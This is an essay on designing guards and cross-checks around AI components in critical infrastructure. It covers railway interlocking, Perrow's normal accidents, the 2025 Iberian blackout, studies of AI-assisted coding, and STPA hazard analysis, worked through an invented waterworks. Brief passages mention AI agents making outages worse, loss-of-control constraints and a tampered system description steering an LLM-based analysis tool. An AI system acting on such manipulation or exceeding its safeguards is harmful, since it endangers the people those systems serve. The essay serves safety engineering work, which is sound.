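# Designing guard rails and cross-checks into complex critical systems that use AI

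## What it means for engineers to understand a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off a service that society depends on. Common examples are power grids, waterworks, railways and air traffic control. Much of their machinery, such as pumps, breakers and signals, runs on operational technology, which is the computers and devices that sense or control physical processes. Some owners now add AI components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Nobody can fully explain how such a component arrives at a particular output, but designers can surround it with simpler equipment that checks its outputs and can override them, much as they did earlier with bought-in software of uncertain quality.

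Jan Przydatek of Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, writes in a foreword to *Safer Complex Systems* (2021), by McDermid, Burton and colleagues, that people who understand a complex system can control it, and that where understanding lags, unexpected behaviour can develop and threaten lives. The report itself concludes that complexity is outstripping engineering methods. It also found that some industries had cut their accident and death rates over long periods, so its warning is more about future safety than the record so far.

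### A junction that cannot give two trains the same track

In 1843–44 the London & Croydon Railway brought the signal levers for Bricklayers Arms Junction, in south London, together in one installation. Nothing stopped a signalman from setting two conflicting routes at once, and a serious crash followed in the 1850s, according to *Train signals*, a short history from Trains Magazine. The lasting remedy was the interlocking, signalling apparatus arranged to prevent conflicting movements. In the mechanical version, each lever connects to a steel bar in a grid. Once a lever has set a route, the crossing bars physically block every lever that would set a conflicting one.

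In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as two trains holding signals to proceed over the same crossing. The trains may not collide, since one of them may be running late. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson includes this dependence on outside conditions in her definition of a hazard in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*. Designers cannot control when the trains arrive, so they work on preventing the conflicting signals.

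A fault is a defect in a part or design, and it can lead to a failure, in which the system departs from what it should do. This happened in the 1988 accident at Clapham Junction in London. According to *Summary of learning* (2023) by RAIB, which investigates rail accidents in the UK, poor working practices during a resignalling project left a loose, uninsulated and redundant wire close to other circuitry. The wire was a fault, but it did no harm until it touched that circuitry. The failure came when a signal that should have shown danger showed proceed instead. A train hit the one ahead, and 35 people died.

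A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without harm. Railways can easily reach one by setting every signal to red and stopping every train, and signal engineers try to design equipment so that a broken part leads to this state. They call a failure that may instead create danger, as at Clapham, a "wrong side failure". The rail regulator's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* explains the term.

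A guard is a separate, simpler part that checks an AI component's inputs or outputs while the system runs and can override the component. The interlocking does a similar job for a human decision-maker. It can stay simple because it only blocks certain lever movements and doesn't hold a timetable or choose routes.

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, such as two instruments measuring one water level. It helps only if no single fault can disable both, which is hard to check in software. In October 2017 a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted without uploading its temporary speed restrictions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a single point of failure in the software affected both the upload and the display where staff might have noticed the loss. Four trains ran without the restrictions, and one approached a level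 crossing well above the temporary limit. Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, and an independent assessor had both reviewed the safety justification and missed the weakness.

### Predicting, explaining, and knowing the limits

For safety purposes, engineers understand a system when they can predict what it will do, explain why, and tell when the prediction stops holding. The steel grid meets all three conditions. An engineer can say which levers will lock when a given lever moves, and can trace the bars to show why. Engineers also know the grid's limits. The bars control only the levers, so if the rod between a lever and its points (the movable rails that steer a train) breaks, the lever's position no longer corresponds to the track. Because engineers knew of this limit, they could design later power-operated interlockings to wait for a signal from the points themselves before releasing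 the next lever.

Being able to predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works is less useful than it appears. Someone who watched a railway signal box for a year might correctly predict every lever movement without learning about the rods that connect the levers to the points, and would go on predicting just as confidently after a rod broke. An engineer who has only test results for an AI component is in much the same position.

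### Too many interactions, or one part nobody can explain

Engineers can lose their understanding of a system when they connect too many parts, even if each part is clear on its own. Leveson calls a system intellectually unmanageable when people cannot thoroughly plan, understand, anticipate and guard against its interactions. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The signals were normal and expected, but the software treated them as a sign of touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash. The legs also met their requirements, but the designers had missed how the legs and software would interact.

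Engineers cannot test every case in a complex system. Leveson's model of the logic in TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, has about 10⁴⁰ states. A computer checking a billion states per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all.

However, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that one piece of reasoning can cover a huge number of cases if the design allows it. The argument for the locking bars, for example, holds under any timetable. Dijkstra proposed that programmers confine themselves to "intellectually manageable programs". They would build in layers, divide problems cleanly, avoid clever tricks, and develop the proof that a program is correct alongside the program itself. He suspected that the effort of understanding such a program need not grow faster than its length.

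Dijkstra thought that software could be virtually free of bugs before the end of the 1970s. That did not happen, and Leveson gives part of the reason, which she calls the "curse of flexibility". Physical parts such as rods and linkages limit how complicated a machine can become, but software has no such limit. A tangled design is at least as easy to write as a clean one, and there is no visible point at which engineers should stop being confident in it. Leveson concedes that making a modern system simple enough to manage may mean giving up more of its purpose than its leaders will accept. She settles for removing what complexity one can while developing stronger methods of analysis.

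An AI component can be hard to understand even on its own, and for a different reason. A learned pump controller might have only three inputs and one output, and its engineers can read every number inside it. But reading them explains very little, because a training process adjusted them until the outputs fitted a set of examples, and no engineer chose any of them as part of a line of reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute the difficulty to this experimental way of developing behaviour, which leaves the inner workings too opaque to support justified confidence. Engineers can still make limited predictions by running the component on an input and seeing what comes out, but without an explanation of its behaviour they can't reliably tell where it will stop behaving well.

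The distinction between a tangled system and an opaque component matters because they need different remedies. Engineers can often make a tangled system understandable again by removing connections and dividing it into modules. Dividing a trained network achieves little, because nobody designed it to have separable parts. An opaque component inside a tangled system makes both problems worse, because engineers tracing an interaction can't follow it past the AI component.

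### Avoiding faults, tolerating them, managing failure

Safety engineers have three classic strategies for making a system dependable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them using four conditions a system can be in: working properly, containing an error (a wrong internal value or configuration), failed safely, or failed unsafely.

Fault avoidance aims to prevent errors through rigorous design and close examination of how the system works. Fault tolerance aims to detect and correct the errors that still occur before they affect the system's behaviour. Failure management handles the errors that are not corrected in time, by steering the system towards a safe failure and then recovering. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. The passengers are late and the operator must take the train out of service, but nobody is hurt. After an unsafe failure, such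 as a crash, recovery is still possible in the sense that the railway can reopen with revised signalling, but the losses are far greater.

Conventional critical systems rely mainly on fault avoidance. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for AI components, because it requires understanding that training does not provide. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative and rely mainly on fault tolerance, in which guards or different back-up components watch the AI as it runs. This works only if someone can state what counts as an error, since the guard needs something to check against. Failure management suits uses where some failures are acceptable, but Bloomfield and Rushby would not rely on it where a failure would be irreversible.

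Leveson, writing about nuclear command and control, rejects the view that guarding an opaque part is enough and would prohibit AI there altogether because nobody can assure it. Neither she nor those who favor guards assume that the AI component is safe. They disagree over whether anything built around it can make up for that, and the answer probably depends on how well engineers understand the underlying process. Nineteenth-century steam power is a discouraging precedent. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes how engineers tried to add safety devices to high-pressure boilers, but the boilers kept exploding because nobody yet knew what happened inside them.

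### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial plant with the Purdue Model, which arranges its equipment in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the office network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and seven other agencies use the model to classify uses of AI in their joint guidance.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
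|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Their readings train models and reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Compact, pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
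| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant records and production management | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and AI agents help with workflows; other models analyse plant data for threats |

The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show how common each use is. In the list, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which generate text, are used mostly on the business side. Most of the uses end in an alert or a recommendation that a person can ignore. A model's output is most likely to move machinery directly at level 1.

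An owner may also acquire an AI component unintentionally. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that vendors now build AI into some operational technology, for tasks such as predicting changes in a power grid's frequency, and that some of these products may need an internet connection to work. A plant's engineers then have an opaque component they did not train, and possibly a link to an outside network.

### An invented waterworks

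In this invented example, a learned controller runs the pumps that fill a small waterworks' reservoir. The reservoir has a floor area of 500 m² and straight walls, and it overflows when the water reaches 5.00 m. The maximum inflow is 0.5 m³/s. The controller learned from past records to keep the town supplied while pumping when electricity is cheap. It operates at level 1, with direct command of the pumps. We assume that it gives two unsafe commands a year, meaning commands that would cause a hazard if the pumps carried them out and nothing intervened.

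There are three hazards. The reservoir can overflow and flood the ground around it. It can run dry, leaving homes, hospitals and fire hydrants without water. The water can also receive the wrong dose of disinfectant when pumping changes suddenly, because the dosing equipment follows the inflow. Stopping the pumps is a safe state for overflow, but only until the town uses up the stored water.

Nobody at this waterworks can explain the controller, but the staff can explain the reservoir. With the pumps at full flow and nobody drawing water, the level rises by 0.5 ÷ 500 = 0.001 m each second, or 6 cm a minute, so from 4.40 m the operators have ten minutes before it spills. They also know that a stuck level sensor or an inflow they had not counted would make this calculation wrong. They cannot calculate the right disinfectant dose as simply, because it depends on the quality of the incoming water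 as well as its flow, and they need a chemical measurement to find out whether the dose was right.

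## How systems fail when no one understands the whole

The waterworks controller could issue an unsafe command even when the controller, the pumps and the dosing equipment all meet their specifications. Suppose the dosing equipment takes up to five minutes to adjust the disinfectant to a change in inflow, as its specification allows. One night the price of electricity drops, and the controller takes the pumps from idle to full flow in a single step, which nobody had forbidden. Over the next five minutes, up to 150 m³ of water (0.5 m³/s for 300 seconds) enters the reservoir with too little disinfectant.

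Better parts would not help this waterworks, because no part failed. Reliability is how consistently a part meets its specification, and engineers can measure it for one pump on a test bench. Safety depends on what the parts do together, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting interactions among three or more. Most interactions are harmless, but there are far too many to test.

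### Perrow's normal accidents

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, is the best-known account of such failures. It starts with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the command to close. Another instrument suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered.

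Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the structure of some systems makes them inevitable sooner or later, even if they are rare. He blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot directly see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part reaches the others quickly, with little slack to absorb it. A university is complex, but its staff can usually leave a problem for a week without harm. Engineers can follow what is going on in a dam, even though it is tightly coupled. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both properties.

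He also thought that no way of organising the staff could cope with both complexity and tight coupling. People need freedom to investigate when a complex system behaves strangely, whereas a tightly coupled system needs immediate, rehearsed responses under central control. An organisation that trains its operators for one will tend to be bad at the other.

Perrow argues that added safety devices can make matters worse, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added zirconium plates at a late stage to guard against a meltdown. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. People may also use up the safety margin a device gives them, as when ships with radar sail faster in fog.

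The same criticism applies to guards around AI components. If a guard stops the waterworks' pumps because of a false high reading, it prevents no flood, and if nobody notices, the town gets closer to running out of water.

### Better design or better organisations

Nancy Leveson accepts that accidents arise from interactions but denies that they are inevitable. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and three colleagues argued that Perrow was too pessimistic, partly because he considered too few of the remedies available to engineers. Duplicating parts does add complexity, but designers can also remove interactions, or state a constraint that the whole system must obey and make sure that something enforces it. On this view, an accident shows that a constraint was missing or unenforced. The waterworks needs only a short constraint: inflow must not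 rise faster than the dosing equipment can adjust.

The weak point is that somebody has to think of the constraint before the accident. An engineer had done so before Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. The engineer, who worked for the manufacturer, warned that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The accident looks more like a failure to pass on knowledge than an interaction beyond anyone's understanding.

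Another objection came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley, who in the 1980s studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their cases included air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, rank governs routine work, but when flying gets busy, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crews seemed able to switch between central control and local freedom, which Perrow had thought impossible.

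However, these organisations practise constantly and spend heavily, and the researchers chose them for their good records. The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, although the United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

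Neither Perrow's theory nor high-reliability theory is easy to refute. A follower of Perrow can claim that any safe system must be less tightly coupled than it looked, and an organisation can lose the "high-reliability" label after a disaster. Airline accident rates fell over a long period while aircraft and their software grew more complicated, which counts against a strong reading of Perrow. Detailed investigations of single accidents are more informative because they can show whether anyone could have foreseen the interaction that caused the accident.

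### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off power to about 55 million people, nearly all in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate, and their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) does not list AI among the causes. The blackout is useful here because the investigators traced the collapse through many pieces of conventional equipment, several of which were meant to protect something.

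The deciding factor in the collapse was voltage, which depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and may produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

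That day, wind and solar plants were generating about 70% of Spain's electricity, mostly in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running to steady the voltage. The wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage.

About half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing, in two episodes of a few minutes each. Operators calmed the swings using a protocol that the French and Spanish grid companies shared. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how this also raised the voltage. Operators reconnected ten lines and cut exports to France, so each line carried less power and absorbed less reactive power. They had also disconnected some reactors, large coils that hold the voltage down. At 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was within its limits, but the peninsula blacked out 84 seconds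 later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
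| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | Protection opens the alternating-current lines to France. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects. |

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates how the first drop in output raised the voltage. At a typical power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for every MW it generates, so a cut of 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. When the plants behind the Granada transformer disconnected, another 165 MVAr of absorption was lost. The voltage rose again, past the point at which more plants' own protection would act.

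Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant from the grid to protect its equipment. Disconnection is a safe state for the plant, but it endangered the grid because each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for its neighbours. Each owner could have checked the protection logic on its own plant and found nothing wrong.

Load shedding also made the voltage problem worse. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally restores the balance between supply and demand. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel confirmed that it worked as intended, but its designers had planned mainly for shortages of generation. The disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried even less power. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. The protection on the lines to France also worked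 as intended and kept the collapse from spreading across Europe.

Some parts of the grid did not meet their specifications in the blackout. ENTSO-E's panel found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, and that some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. Its protection was measuring the voltage on the other side. Albustami and Taha point out that control rooms generally do not monitor the voltages that trigger such devices, so operators could see acceptable readings while plants were about to disconnect.

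Investigators do not know why some of the plants disconnected. Some owners told investigators they kept no record of such events, according to an engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*. The panel did not assign liability, and companies are still disputing it. Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) reported a new claim in November 2026.

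Much of this fits Perrow's account. A fix for one problem helped cause another, protective devices worsened the collapse, and events moved too fast for people to intervene. At 12:32 operators had about 58% of their reactor capacity connected, and they had to switch in the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Excessive voltage had not caused any earlier European blackout.

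But the case for Leveson's view is stronger, at least on whether anyone could have prevented the cascade. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said voltage control is "something we've been able to do for decades". In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW already helped to control voltage, and France could switch about half of its shunt reactors automatically. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. The panel also noted that a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe had very similar root causes.

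This argument is easier to make in hindsight, since 49 experts took most of a year to assemble the list of causes. Bialek also doubts that engineers yet know enough to write all the constraints they need. Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software. Engineers understand a single inverter well, but not what thousands of them do together. The panel traced the first of the two swings to equipment of this kind. Better design can prevent a repeat of the April 2025 blackout, but it is less clear that it can prevent failures that no one has anticipated.

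### What AI adds

Investigators could check a plant's protection setting against the rule it broke because the setting was a number someone had chosen. If a learned controller had decided when plants should disconnect, there might have been no such number to check. Learned controllers also make Leveson's method harder to apply, because designers looking for dangerous interactions need some account of what each part will do in unusual conditions.

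AI components can also tighten coupling by using up slack. If the waterworks' operators never let the water rise above 4.00 m, they have nearly 17 minutes before the reservoir overflows at full inflow. A learned controller might learn to fill it to 4.70 m on nights when electricity is cheap to save money, which would leave only five minutes. The controller would be doing what its owners trained it to do, but nobody would have weighed the savings against the lost time. If a hundred waterworks bought the same product, their pumps might all start within the same minute when the electricity price fell, and the grid would connect sites that share no pipes.

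Faster automation can be useful. The Iberian panel recommended switching reactors automatically because people had been too slow. A reactor switch can follow a simple rule that engineers can check in advance, but an AI agent, a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions, is much harder to check. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to let such agents respond first when online services break down. Hochstein expects them to fix many problems, but also to make a difficult failure worse one day, leaving the people who arrive late to make sense of both the original problem and everything the agents did. He offers no data for this forecast, but although an AI agent is far more complicated than a metal plate, the failure he describes is the kind Perrow worried about with safety devices.

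### Code that its own engineers have not read

Spanish engineers at least understood each inverter individually. AI tools that write software could weaken even this understanding of individual parts, because they can produce code faster than anyone can read it. Researchers have begun to measure how well programmers understand the code they submit.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one small Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and gave the participants the unexpected task of finding them.

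| Code | Planted errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

The AI-assisted code was much more familiar to participants than a stranger's code would have been, and the gap between it and code they wrote alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants took about 14½ minutes to write a program with the chatbot and nearly 25 without it, and then spent only 30 seconds longer searching the AI-assisted program for errors. These times are estimates that allow for differences between people and tasks. Participants missed 20% of the errors in AI-assisted code, against 11.5% in their own. For most software the time saved is worth that, but for a pump controller the missed errors matter more. The researchers saw no obvious difference in screen recordings of how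 people tested the two programs, and ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

The effect looks larger when the AI does more of the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, conventionally a large effect, on 12 questions about their own code. Novices using the agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it, so a manager could not have told from the finished product who understood it.

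All the students then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. Within the agent group, students who approved changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but each of these subgroups had only a handful of students. The file-by-file reviewers also had stronger backgrounds to begin with, yet they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

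Other experiments found a similar effect or none. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 12 of 29 students who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of 26 who had worked without it, though recalling a line is a weak test of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers changing an existing program took half as long with the GitHub Copilot assistant but understood the program no better. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered questions about code equally well with and without AI help, scoring 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. Most scored near the maximum, so harder questions might have shown a difference.

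It is hard to know how far these findings apply to critical systems. Many of the participants were students, and they worked on small programs for an hour or two. The two experiments with planted errors and the web game used models well behind today's best. A better model makes fewer errors, but its users also have less reason to look for them. None of the experiments tested what a team knows about a large control system it has maintained for years. Three participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues saw little or no difference between their own code and the AI's, but expected one in larger programs.

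## Finding the hazards and deciding what the AI may do

Before choosing any equipment, designers have to work out what the system must never do, and then decide which commands an AI component may give. Good programming cannot fix a mistake made at this stage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to faults in the requirements themselves or in the hazard analysis behind them.

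### From a loss to an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's view that accidents happen when nothing enforces a necessary constraint. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from losses, meaning anything stakeholders cannot accept. At the waterworks, the losses are illness or injury, flood damage, and a town without water.

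The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas advise them to describe each hazard as a state of the whole system rather than of an individual part. "The level sensor fails" is a cause, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other causes of the same flood. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The waterworks' three hazards (overflow, too little water and a wrong dose of disinfectant) already fit this advice.

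The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The waterworks' operators set targets for the learned controller and can switch it off. The controller commands the pumps, and a sensor reports the water level to it. The dosing equipment follows the inflow on its own.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives four conditions a controller should meet. Its goals must include the safety constraints, it must be able to affect the process, it must be able to observe the process's state, and it must contain a model of the process. The learned controller can affect the process but falls short on the other three conditions. It learned to keep the town supplied cheaply, with no goal concerning disinfectant. It receives the water level but no data from the dosing equipment, and nobody can read whatever model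 of the reservoir it has formed.

The analysts now ask when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. In STPA, they consider four possibilities, shown here for the command to run the pumps.

| How the command goes wrong | Unsafe command at the waterworks | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller leaves the pumps off while the level is low and the town is drawing water | Too little water |
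| Given when it should not be | The controller takes the pumps from idle to full flow in one step | Wrong dose |
| Given too early or too late | The controller starts filling too late to prepare for the morning peak | Too little water |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller keeps pumping when the reservoir is nearly full | Overflow |

Each entry states the context in which a command is unsafe, because the designers would have left out a command that was always unsafe. The analysts can fill in this table without knowing how the controller works, since they need only know its possible commands and understand the reservoir. This makes this part of STPA well suited to opaque components.

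### Why the controller might give that command

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or why a safe one might have no effect. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a lander like the one lost on Mars. The false touchdown signal changes the computer's record to "on the ground" while the craft is still in the air, so the computer shuts off the engines, which would be correct if the craft had landed.

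At the waterworks, the level sensor might stick at 4.20 m while the pumps run at full flow and nobody draws water. The controller keeps pumping, and the reservoir overflows 800 seconds (just over 13 minutes) later. In another scenario, the sensor works, but the training records contain no levels above 4.50 m because operators had always stopped the pumps by then, so nobody knows what the controller will do at 4.60 m. In a third, the controller correctly commands the pumps to stop, but a jammed switch keeps them running.

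Scenarios about the learned part itself are harder to write. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists common causes of error, including gaps in the training data, poor performance in rare situations, and reliance on accidental patterns. One image classifier distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The pump controller might have learned that demand always falls late in the evening, and leave the pumps off on the night of a large fire. Analysts can use such a list to think of scenarios, but they can't tell whether it includes every cause of error in this controller.

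They can still turn what they have found into safety constraints. Suppose the town draws 0.6 m³/s for two hours each morning, which is 0.1 m³/s more than the pumps can deliver. Even at full flow, the level then falls by 0.1 ÷ 500 = 0.0002 m each second, or 1.44 m over the two hours. The waterworks' constraints include:

- The pumps must stop before the level reaches 5.00 m, even if the reading that the controller uses is wrong.
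- Inflow must not rise faster than the dosing equipment can follow.
- The reservoir must hold at least 1.44 m of usable water when the morning peak begins.

None of these mentions a device. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution so early can hide better ones. Where engineers do not yet know a figure, such as the fastest safe rise in inflow, the handbook's examples use "TBD". Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. Here, if wrongly dosed water enters the reservoir, staff must detect it and keep it from reaching the town.

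### How STPA compares with older methods

Older methods mostly look for failures. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Either method would probably find the waterworks' stuck sensor, but would not readily reveal the sudden rise in inflow when electricity gets cheap, because no part has failed.

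Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Independent tests support only part of this. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students in three groups analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with each group using a different method on each system.

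| Method | Requirements found | Types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most but also took the longest. Its lead over FMEA is smaller per hour of work, with STPA finding about 23 percentage points an hour and FMEA about 21. The percentages are shares of everything the three methods found together, so they don't measure how much all three missed. There were only three group reports for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

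*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) contradicts the handbook more directly. One researcher applied STPA to a car's collision-avoidance system, and another applied FMEA without seeing the STPA results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, but only 13 were the same. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA included a way of ranking risks. Each method had only one analyst, so some of the difference may come from the analysts.

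The small overlap suggests that there are hazards neither analyst found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. The same calculation gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, against the 30 that the two analysts found. The estimate assumes that the searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find, so it is rough and probably too low. For a critical system, it seems worth paying for both methods, preferably with a different person using each.

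### Trials on AI systems

Evidence that STPA works on systems containing AI is newer and weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied it to a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice. Both analyses found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google, though it concerned the reliability of online services. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects behind at least four major incidents. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented the incidents, though this is easier to conclude in hindsight.

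Some researchers have adapted the method for learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends it to the development process, so that choices about training data also count as control actions. In a comparison by its own developers, the extended version found hazards that plain STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to controllers that learn by trial and error, which are closely related to the waterworks' controller.

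The constraints may also be harder to use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced general-purpose AI and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. Measuring those capabilities is an unsolved problem, unlike measuring whether water is below 5.00 m, so this constraint is closer to a research goal than a rule a machine could enforce.

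AI can also do the hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a large language model to draft an STPA. The paper then applies STPA to the tool. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report sent out with unresolved validation errors. Such a tool could usefully add to a human team's list of hazards, but using it to replace the team would be riskier, because a hazard missing from the list may never get a guard.

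### How much authority to give the AI

Once the designers know which commands are dangerous, they can choose a role for the AI. The simplest choice is not to use it. In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs and whether they can maintain an AI system. A timer that fills the reservoir overnight between two fixed levels would get some of the savings from cheap electricity, and an engineer could check it in an afternoon. The owners should compare the learned controller with that timer rather than with the most wasteful way of running the pumps.

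An AI that only gives advice cannot directly move machinery, and staff can ignore it while they learn how good it is. In the agencies' invented example, a system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, with false alarms rare enough not to wear out the operators. The only risk the example lists is that staff replace equipment too early. STPA's "not given" row would add a second risk, that staff come to rely on the system and stop making their own checks, and it gives no warning before a generator fails.

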